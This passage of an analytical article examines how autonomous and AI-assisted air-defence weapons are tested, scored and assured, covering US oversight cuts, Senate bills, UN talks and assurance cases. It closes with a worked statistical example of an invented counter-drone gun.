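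The other argument is that nobody has shown such systems to be reliable enough. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took this position in February 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use them. It said that frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and refused to supply Claude for them. It did not reject such weapons in principle and accepted that they might become important to national defence. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes.

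Anthropic's claim was about reliability, while the Pentagon's was mainly about who decides how the military uses a product. Anthropic gave no error rate and named no task, so outsiders cannot check its claim the way they could check a test result. The claim is still plausible, because a general-purpose model has a far wider range of inputs than a close-in gun and its developers keep replacing it. The burden of proof also falls on whoever claims that a weapon is safe to operate unsupervised. But Anthropic's claim does not apply to Phalanx, which has no language model in it.

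How much a supervisor adds also depends on the target. Anti-ship missiles are easy to recognise over open sea, so a supervisor there has few mistakes to catch and uses up time that the defence needs. A supervisor can add more near an airport, where a slow object is usually harmless and there is time to check it. Even targets that are easy to recognise need care. Before Patriot destroyed the F-18, it classified a false detection as a ballistic missile. No crew would confuse a ballistic missile with an aircraft, but the supervisor's job was to doubt that the missile existed.

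Testers could compare the arrangements directly with the weapon disconnected. Suppose they want to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system wrongly engages fewer than one harmless object in 20,000. Patriot's rate in 2003 was roughly one wrongful engagement per 20,000 sorties. They would need about 60,000 harmless tracks without a wrongful engagement. Software can process those tracks without a crew. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, a crew has to judge only 60 cases, which testers can hide among simulated attacks. They could then count how many of the 60 false alarms the crew stopped and how many simulated attacks it let through while deciding.

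## Checking who ran, scored and published the tests

Testers who work for the organisation that wants a weapon have a reason to score doubtful cases generously. The US Army faced this problem with the Sergeant York, a tank-mounted air defence gun of the early 1980s. A radar adapted from the F-16 fighter's found aircraft, and a computer classified and ranked them and aimed the two 40-millimetre cannon, leaving the crew little to do but fire. Ford Aerospace built the gun, but the Army wrote the requirements, ran most of the early tests and judged the results.

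According to press accounts, the computer swung the guns towards the spectators at a demonstration for officers and politicians in February 1982. A Ford manager blamed water that had got into the electronics when the vehicle was washed for the event. Journalists later reported that the radar had trouble picking out helicopters near the ground, and that one gun had locked on to a latrine's extractor fan.

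The most damaging dispute was over a live shot at a drone. Testers had fitted the drone with reflectors that made it easier for the radar to detect. The gun knocked it off course, and a range safety officer then blew it up by remote control. Both steps have ordinary explanations. A small drone reflects less than the aircraft it stands in for, and a damaged drone has to come down before it leaves the range. But the explosion looked like a kill by the gun, and critics accused the Army of faking it. They would have had much less to dispute if a rule published before the test had stated how many reflectors the drone would carry and how to score a drone destroyed by the safety officer.

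Congress had already created the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) attributes that vote to scandals that included the Sergeant York's test failures and the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The first director, John Krings, took office in 1985, in time to oversee the Sergeant York's final tests. He concluded that in simulated battles the gun had not protected friendly troops adequately and had too often been out of service, although it was better than the older Vulcan.

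Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. Supporters and critics could both cite Krings, because a gun can be better than the old one without being good enough to protect troops. By then Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond the gun's range, so even a perfect score against nearby drones would not have shown that the gun could do its job.

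### What the test office does

The Army, Navy and Air Force, rather than DOT&E, usually run operational tests. Each has its own test agency, separate from the managers who buy weapons. DOT&E approves the test plans, can send observers, has a legal right to the data and writes its own assessment. For major programmes, the Pentagon cannot begin full-rate production until DOT&E's director has reported whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

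But the director cannot veto the weapon, and the Pentagon may buy it even after a bad report. The office's influence therefore depends on who reads its findings. Its staff can also be too cautious, because they face no consequences if a useful weapon reaches soldiers a year late.

The production rule has had less effect on missile defence because the United States deployed GMD in 2004, while engineers were still developing it. The MDA runs and scores its own flight tests and publishes the record, and DOT&E assesses the tests separately. Their disagreement over FTG-02, a 2006 test in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow, shows the value of a second scorer.

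DOT&E's public reports contain general judgements, for example that GMD can stop "a small number" of missiles. Its classified reports contain estimated kill probabilities, target signatures and specific weaknesses. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report with no restrictions on who may read it.

### The cuts since May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate work that the law did not require or that others already did, and to reduce its staff. GAO audited the results a year later. Warren's office quotes its figures:

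| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

Some of those posts are administrative, so the real workload per assessor is higher. In February 2026, the list also included only 15 of the Pentagon's roughly 110 rapid-acquisition efforts, which use a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases.

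In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the officers who assess individual programmes say they now cover more programmes than before, fields they do not know well, or both. They see a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. They also worry that the armed services could choose the rapid route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

Hegseth's order also ended the support contract of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. The staff who remained after the cuts had trouble getting at the data for about two months and lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes. In its covering letter, GAO raised the possibility of a Pentagon-owned data store, which would prevent a contract dispute from cutting off access to the evidence.

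Much of this evidence comes from interviews with officials whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, so they had a reason to stress the damage. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that went undetected because of the cuts, but its audit ended 13 months after the order, too soon to expect it to find one. It also reported that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. However, the loss of data access and secure rooms is not a matter of opinion, and an assessor with nearly three times as many programmes will have less time for each.

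The Pentagon argues that independent oversight had become slow and duplicated work the services already did. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Supporters of faster acquisition also want to combine developmental and operational testing, so that the same flight helps engineers find faults and provides evidence about combat performance.

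Combining tests makes sense when live shots are so expensive. In December 2025, GAO recommended that programmes involve testers earlier and test in shorter cycles. That supports bringing in independent testers sooner, but not reducing their number. Combining tests also makes it more important to choose carefully which runs count, because engineers need to keep adjusting the system while assessors need it to stay the same.

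The argument from savings is weaker. The projected $300 million would pay for little more than one GMD intercept test and is about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget proposed for 2027. Warren's office, citing GAO, says the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation by May 2026. DOT&E began an analysis of its staffing and workload only after Congress asked.

In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense connects the cuts with Golden Dome. He calls their timing "suspicious" and says officials know that space-based interceptors will do badly in real tests, but offers no evidence that they know this. His more modest point, that Congress will have less information about an expensive and unproven system, follows directly from the staffing figures.

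### Why secrecy prolongs disputes

An outsider who doubts a result needs the telemetry, the measurements that an interceptor or target transmits during flight. Without it, Lewis and Postol had to measure Patriot's misses from television footage. An official with the telemetry may know that critics are wrong but cannot explain why in public because the data are classified. The critics then have no reason to change their minds, and both sides can repeat themselves for years.

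Publishing everything would create a different problem. Telemetry could tell an enemy which features a kill vehicle uses to recognise a warhead, and the enemy could then build decoys with the same features. Other information is much less useful to an attacker:

| Information | What outsiders could check | What an attacker might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | Whether a near miss counts as a success | Very little |
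| Attempts, hits and "no tests" | The success rate and confidence bound | Roughly how many missiles to send |
| Test conditions | The operating envelope | Which conditions nobody has tested |
| Telemetry | Whether the system chose the right object | How to deceive it |

Governments also have a reason to publish selectively, since a bad test record may invite an attack that a good one might have deterred. Suppose a system hits in 12 of 20 tests, a rate of 60 per cent. If officials announce every hit but only half of the eight misses, every published result will be true, but the public will see 12 hits in 16 tests, a rate of 75 per cent.

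On 30 July 2026 Amy Henninger, the director of DOT&E, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The reports had been public, but readers now need a military identity card. The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Henninger had promised at her nomination hearing to keep the public informed "to the maximum extent possible".

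Its argument is somewhat persuasive for future reports, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a weakness together. It is barely persuasive for old reports, which any foreign government could have copied years ago. The restriction also did not work at first. POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, found that the old reports were still available by direct link on 17 August, and it republished them. When Responsible Statecraft asked a defence official about the links, the official did not deny that they worked.

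Officials had also taken the reports offline after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they still gave printed copies to news organisations. If the new restriction extends to future editions, the public will lose access to assessments like the one for fiscal 2025, which criticised the threats and simulations in missile defence tests.

### Remedies that do not require full disclosure

Outside experts with security clearances can examine evidence that the public cannot see, as Godfrey's team did in the dispute over the 1997 decoy software. A panel needs members whom the programme did not choose, permission to publish a conclusion, and access to the raw data. The five scientists who reviewed the same software in 1999 did not have the raw data. Such reviews are also slow, and the Pentagon did not appoint Godfrey until nine years after the flight.

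Fixing the scoring rules before the test is cheaper and reveals almost nothing sensitive. If a rule includes classified details, the programme can give GAO a sealed copy beforehand, and GAO's auditors can check the score against it afterwards. Fixed rules would probably have settled the argument over FTG-02, but they don't stop a programme from testing against an easy target.

Summary counts let outsiders calculate a confidence bound. Before it knows the results, a programme should promise to publish these counts, or it will be tempted to stop publishing them after a bad year. The MDA has published such counts for years, so Golden Dome's managers would need a specific reason to release less. Counts are most useful with a brief description of the test conditions, such as "night, one decoy, no jamming", although that gives an attacker some help.

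American law bars contractors from scoring their own weapons in the operational tests of major programmes. Their staff may take part only as far as they would in combat, for example by maintaining equipment. These rules do not cover developmental tests, such as the live Patriot shot of June 2025, or company advertising. They also do not remove the buyer's incentive to favour a weapon. For example, both the Army and Ford wanted the Sergeant York gun to succeed.

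Scoring rules and counts are the best place to start, because a programme could adopt both before its next test. Cleared panels are better kept for disputes where people agree on the rule but disagree about what happened.

### The Senate bills of June 2026

Two U.S. Senate bills would make testing autonomous weapons a legal duty. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, known as the HALO Act, on 8 June 2026. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed sponsored the other bill, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act.

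Both would require realistic testing whichever acquisition route a weapon takes and whether or not it is on DOT&E's list. For the weapons they cover, that would close the gap left by the rapid-acquisition efforts outside the list. They differ most on air and missile defence:

| | HALO Act | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks | Required if they use AI | Exempt |
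| Senior review of those defences | Only if the engagement zone includes dense population or essential civilian infrastructure | Exempt |
| Modified versions | New review if algorithms, missions, settings or targets differ materially | A "substantially similar" variant keeps its approval |

A laser that defends a base beside El Paso would probably need review under the HALO Act, and officials would have to certify that it could distinguish military targets from civilian ones in cluttered surroundings. The Coons–Reed bill's rule on variants is risky for learned components because two versions of a classifier can look similar on paper but make different mistakes. However, approval for weapons that are not exempt would expire after three years.

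The HALO Act would make DOT&E keep a central record of weapon failures and unintended behaviour. That record could provide a count of wrongful engagements, which the border laser's published results lack. Under the bill, tests "may" also examine whether operators have enough time to reject a machine's recommendation. Requiring this with "shall" would be much better, because a rejection that comes too late is useless.

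Neither testing clause sets a minimum success rate, a maximum error rate or a number of trials. Both would also add work for an office with 30 authorised civilian posts. Without more staff, the new duties could lead to approvals that nobody has had time to examine.

The HALO Act went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and neither bill appears to have advanced since. Congress often passes such measures as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The House passed its version of that act in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The act was still unfinished on 17 November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. That may improve the bills' prospects,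 since all three sponsors are Democrats, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

### Britain's rules

*JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, sets out the UK Ministry of Defence's main rules on military AI. The rules cover all AI, from office software to weapons. Project teams must plan verification and validation across a system's whole life and assess its ethical risks. Defence organisations must name senior people who are accountable for the system's responsible use. Like the American manual on testing AI, the rules largely leave each project to set its own numerical limits.

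Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E, which must by law send Congress an unclassified assessment of weapon tests every year. The Defence Safety Authority, a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence, is independent of the people who buy and operate equipment, but it deals with safety, which might include whether a missile endangers its own crew, and does not publish how often missiles hit their targets.

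Britain also relies on a private company, QinetiQ, to run many of its test ranges. QinetiQ is one of the firms that developed DragonFire, a laser weapon the ministry has tested at the QinetiQ-run Hebrides range. This overlap does not make the results wrong, because the company that runs a range does not necessarily score the shots, and the government's own defence laboratory also works on the programme. But anyone relying on a British success rate needs to know who calculated it, because there is no annual public assessment to compare it with.

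### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent the last three years drafting elements of a possible agreement.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, would have states use testing and evaluation to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. States would also review changes that significantly affect how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, presumably including some retraining of a learned classifier. They would exchange practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets, so one government would have little means of checking another's tests.

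The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Consensus gave every state a veto over the wording. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It campaigns for a treaty, but anyone can check these deletions against the drafts. It does not list the testing clause among them. Even if that clause survived, a duty to test is much weaker if it does not specify what the tests must establish, such as reliability.

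The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that governments gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. It mentions no agreement on testing. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once, and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. To apply such a ban, states would have to decide how many trials are needed to show that a weapon is predictable, under what conditions to run them, and who may see the results.

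## Combining the evidence into one defensible claim

Someone deciding whether to deploy a defence system has to reach one conclusion from intercept tests, simulations, false-alarm logs and crew exercises. They can use an assurance case, which is a written argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. An assurance case shows where evidence is missing, but adds no new evidence.

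The main claim is at the top of the argument, for example that a gun stops at least 90 per cent of small drones in any weather. The level below contains sub-claims that together should establish it, such as that testers scored the trials correctly and that the gun they tested is the one on sale. Each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims or directly on evidence, such as a test report.

Engineers call a doubt that would invalidate one of these steps a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as film of the gun missing its target in fog. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence fails to support the claim. If every test took place in July, for instance, the results provide little support for a claim about "any weather", though the claim could still be true.

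*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through a case for software reliability that starts with a report that the system passed N tests. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the analyst changes the claim to N successive passes with no other failures. The analyst must then show that the method of marking results was correct, that the test procedure was sound and that the testers used the actual software. Bloomfield and Rushby also want a written claim that nothing else could have spoiled the tests, because without it the sub-claims only suggest the conclusion.

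### From industrial safety to machine learning

Assurance cases began as safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. They were meant to make operators argue explicitly that their plant was safe. Engineers now write such cases for railways, aircraft, medical devices and weapons.

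Machine learning makes these arguments harder to write because training data replace much of the specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version of the University of York's method for learned components. The six stages of AMLAS cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Developers produce part of the argument at each stage and repeat the deployment stage whenever they install an update.

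*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a program that finds road signs. The developers need images for every workable combination of conditions, find they have too few with heavy rain, and add artificial ones. A separate team collects the verification data and deliberately includes a larger share of difficult cases than the program would normally meet. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting success rate does not estimate performance in ordinary use.

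SACE, York's method for complete autonomous systems, has eight stages, from defining the operating context to verification. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) divide the main argument into two parts. Developers must show that the system is safe inside its defined operating conditions, and that it remains safe if it leaves them. For the second part, the system must recognise the boundary in time, without recognising it falsely or switching rapidly back and forth.

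Neither method supplies the numbers that are hardest to set. SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics among their open questions. SACE also covers only one system at a time, so it would miss the risk that two batteries mistake each other's interceptors for incoming missiles.

Another difficulty for defence is that both methods are about safety. A gun that never fired would be safe for airliners but would not protect anyone. Paterson and colleagues describe a wildfire-alert system whose developers treated missed fires and false alerts as equally legitimate hazards. A defence case should likewise treat a missed attack as a hazard.

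### Confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written its safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that he blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

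People draw different lessons from this. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that a case prepared with proper skill would have saved the aircraft. That quotation is a criticism of how people wrote this case, and it gives safety cases more credit than their opponents do. (Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename them "risk cases", but the government refused, according to Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).)

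Assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because the people who write one set out to support a conclusion and choose what to include. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, is the most prominent critic of assurance cases. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list post, Leveson (2014) argues that a compulsory process avoids the problem because developers follow it without selecting what to show the regulator.

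A compulsory test plan removes some of that choice. But whoever makes the tests compulsory must first know which ones are sufficient, and regulators have not settled that for learned components.

Supporters of assurance cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who helped write the York guidance, call confirmation bias a credible risk. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a case without this bias.

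Most of the proposed remedies make people search for defeaters. Hawkins wants developers to challenge each level of the argument before they build the next. In his example, the makers of an insulin pump list three hazards, then learn that some earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. They add this hazard, but having missed it gives them a reason to doubt that the list is complete.

Self-criticism of this kind takes little effort, but people who share an assumption may never question it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write a countercase, an argument that the claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A countercase is the more promising remedy when a weapon's buyer and maker both want the weapon to pass, although Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated this approach.

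Listing doubts can make an assurance case look more thorough than it is. One measure in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) is the share of listed doubts that developers have resolved. A team with one serious unresolved doubt could raise its score from 0 out of 1 to 19 out of 20 by adding and answering 19 trivial doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording how serious each doubt is and the reason for dismissing it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case has failed if a serious doubt remains that nobody can remove or reduce.

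### An invented counter-drone system

In this invented example, an autonomous gun is meant to protect an airfield from small drones. Testers flew one quadcopter at a time towards it, in daylight and without jamming, and it stopped 57 of 60. Twelve of the trials took place in rain, including all three misses.

Engineers replaced the classifier after trial 40. By then the testers had completed 10 of the 12 rain trials and seen all three misses. The gun also ran for 400 hours without a false engagement, 300 of them with the old classifier.

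The manufacturer's press release might read:

> Our autonomous system defeats 95 per cent of drones in all weathers, with zero false engagements. Since its latest AI upgrade, it has never missed.

The figures are correct. An assurance case for the same claim would expose its weak points:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are right | Film of all 60 trials | A falling drone was hit | Some drones crashed for other reasons |
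| The gun works in all weathers | 57 of 60 stopped | Rain makes no difference | All three misses happened in rain |
| The results apply to the gun on sale | Software records | The new classifier is at least as good | It has faced only 20 drones |
| The tests resemble attacks | Test logs | Attackers send one drone at a time | A real attacker sends ten, with jamming |
| The gun spares harmless objects | 400 clean hours | The test site was as busy as the airfield | Hardly any aircraft passed |

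The misses in rain are a rebutting defeater, and the change of classifier is an undercutting one. The usual zero-failure and binomial calculations give these one-sided lower bounds at 95 per cent confidence:

| Trials | Stopped | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57 of 60 | 0.88 |
| Dry | 48 of 48 | 0.94 |
| Rain | 9 of 12 | 0.47 |
| New classifier, all weathers | 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| New classifier, rain | 2 of 2 | 0.22 |

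The bound of 0.88 for all trials applies only to the tested mixture, with rain in one trial out of five.

The lack of misses since the upgrade is poor evidence that the upgrade helped. Even if the new classifier changed nothing and the gun misses only in rain, there would be about a 55 per cent chance that all three misses came before the upgrade, because 10 of the 12 rain trials took place before it.

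Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. It is close to zero for useless evidence and close to 1 for strong support. Suppose the claim is that the gun now stops 90 per cent of drones in rain, and the alternative is that it still stops 70 per cent. Two hits in two trials have a probability of 0.81 under the claim and 0.49 under the alternative, which gives a weight of only 0.25. Twelve hits in 12 would give 0.91.

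The lower bounds allow only for luck in a limited number of trials. A list of the doubts they leave out, such as whether the scores were right, is more useful to a buyer than a single figure that combines them. If an assessor were 95 per cent sure of each of the five sub-claims, and the doubts were independent, multiplying the five figures would give 0.77. But the five figures would be guesses, and *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating such confidence is trustworthy.

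### Splitting the results by rain

The manufacturer could object that nobody mentioned rain until the misses appeared. The objection is fair. If rain made no difference, the chance that all three misses would fall among those 12 trials is

(12 × 11 × 10) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.006.

That figure is right only if the analyst had rain in mind before seeing the results. An analyst who also looked at wind, time of day, crew and seven other conditions would have had more chances to find a pattern. With ten unrelated conditions, each covering 12 trials, the chance that at least one contains all three misses is about 6 per cent. If each condition instead split the trials in half, the chance that at least one of those halves contains all three is about 93 per cent.

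Rain is still a plausible cause of the failures, because water weakens radar signals and blurs camera images. The airfield's commander could sensibly avoid relying on the gun in rain until someone tests it further, since an unnecessary precaution would do little harm. The manufacturer has less justification for advertising the 0.94 from dry trials, because anyone who searches the results afterwards can find a group of trials without failures.

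Testers avoid the argument by specifying the split in the test plan, fixing the number of trials in each group and committing to report the results for every group. SACE already requires a plan that justifies how the tests cover individual conditions and their combinations. For both bounds to hold at the same time with 95 per cent confidence, the testers could calculate each at 97.5 per cent. With the same results, the bounds would be 0.93 for dry weather and 0.43 for rain. Planning the split in advance would also have helped the testers notice the small number of rain trials while there was time to add more.

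### The claim that the evidence supports

A defensible version of the press release would say:

In daylight and without jamming, the gun stopped 48 of 48 single quadcopters in dry weather and 9 of 12 in rain. At 95 per cent confidence, these results support success rates of at least 0.94 in dry weather and 0.47 in rain, though we separated the trials by weather after seeing the misses. Two-thirds of the trials used an earlier classifier. With the current one, the gun has stopped 20 of 20, including two in rain. The gun made no false engagements in 400 hours at the test site, which supports a rate below 7.5 per 1,000 hours.

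The bounds assume that the trials were independent, so the manufacturer should also publish the trial dates. The false-engagement figure of 7.5 per 1,000 hours would mean about 66 false engagements in a year of continuous running. The new classifier has only 100 test hours of its own, all without a false engagement, which support a rate below 30 per 1,000 hours.

The manufacturer could remove rain from the claim. Under SACE it would have to show that the gun detects rain in time and responds safely. Handing control to a soldier is one option, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that people can take a long time to regain awareness. They cite about 35 seconds for a driver to steady an automated car's steering after taking over. An airfield would also need some other protection on wet days.

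### The next tests worth paying for

With a limited budget, the buyer should pay for these tests in roughly this order:

1. **Replay the recordings from the first 40 trials through the new classifier.** This is cheap. It shows whether the new classifier detects the three drones that the gun missed, and it helps the buyer decide how much weight the old hits deserve.
2. **Fly 46 drones in rain, spread over many days, and allow one miss.** Passing would show a success rate of at least 0.90 at 95 per cent confidence, in the conditions where the gun looks weakest. A gun that really stops 97 per cent would pass about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for a plan of 29 trials with no misses.
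3. **Run the gun for 3,000 hours beside a busy airfield with its weapon disconnected.** If it selects nothing harmless, the bound falls to one false engagement per 1,000 hours. Four guns could finish in about a month, but the buyer should choose a month with rain and migrating birds.
4. **Send several drones together, then add jamming.** No trial so far covers either condition, and an attacker could choose both. The first few runs should be developmental tests, because finding out how the gun fails is more useful at this stage than a score.

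Another 48 dry trials would be of little value, because even without a miss they would raise the lower bound for dry weather only from 0.94 to 0.97.

### Questions to put to any published claim

1. What counts as success, and who wrote that rule down before the test?
2. Does the percentage refer to shots, targets or whole attacks?
3. How many attempts did the testers make, and how many did they exclude as "no tests"?
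4. What is the lower confidence bound, and at what confidence level?
5. Did the trials take place on different days and with different equipment, or could one fault or one lucky afternoon explain them all?
6. Which version did the testers use, and what has changed since?
7. Which targets, decoys, raid sizes, weather and jamming did the tests include? Which would an attacker choose?
8. If the results come from a simulation, who accredited it, and for what use?
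9. If the claim covers only some conditions, did the testers choose them before seeing the results?
10. How many harmless objects did the system encounter, over how many hours, and how many did it engage?
11. Did any learned component face data from sites and sensors that its developers had never used?
12. Could a person stop a shot, and did the test measure whether they did so in time?
13. Who ran the test, who scored it, and who outside the programme has seen the data?
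14. What result would make the claimant withdraw the claim?
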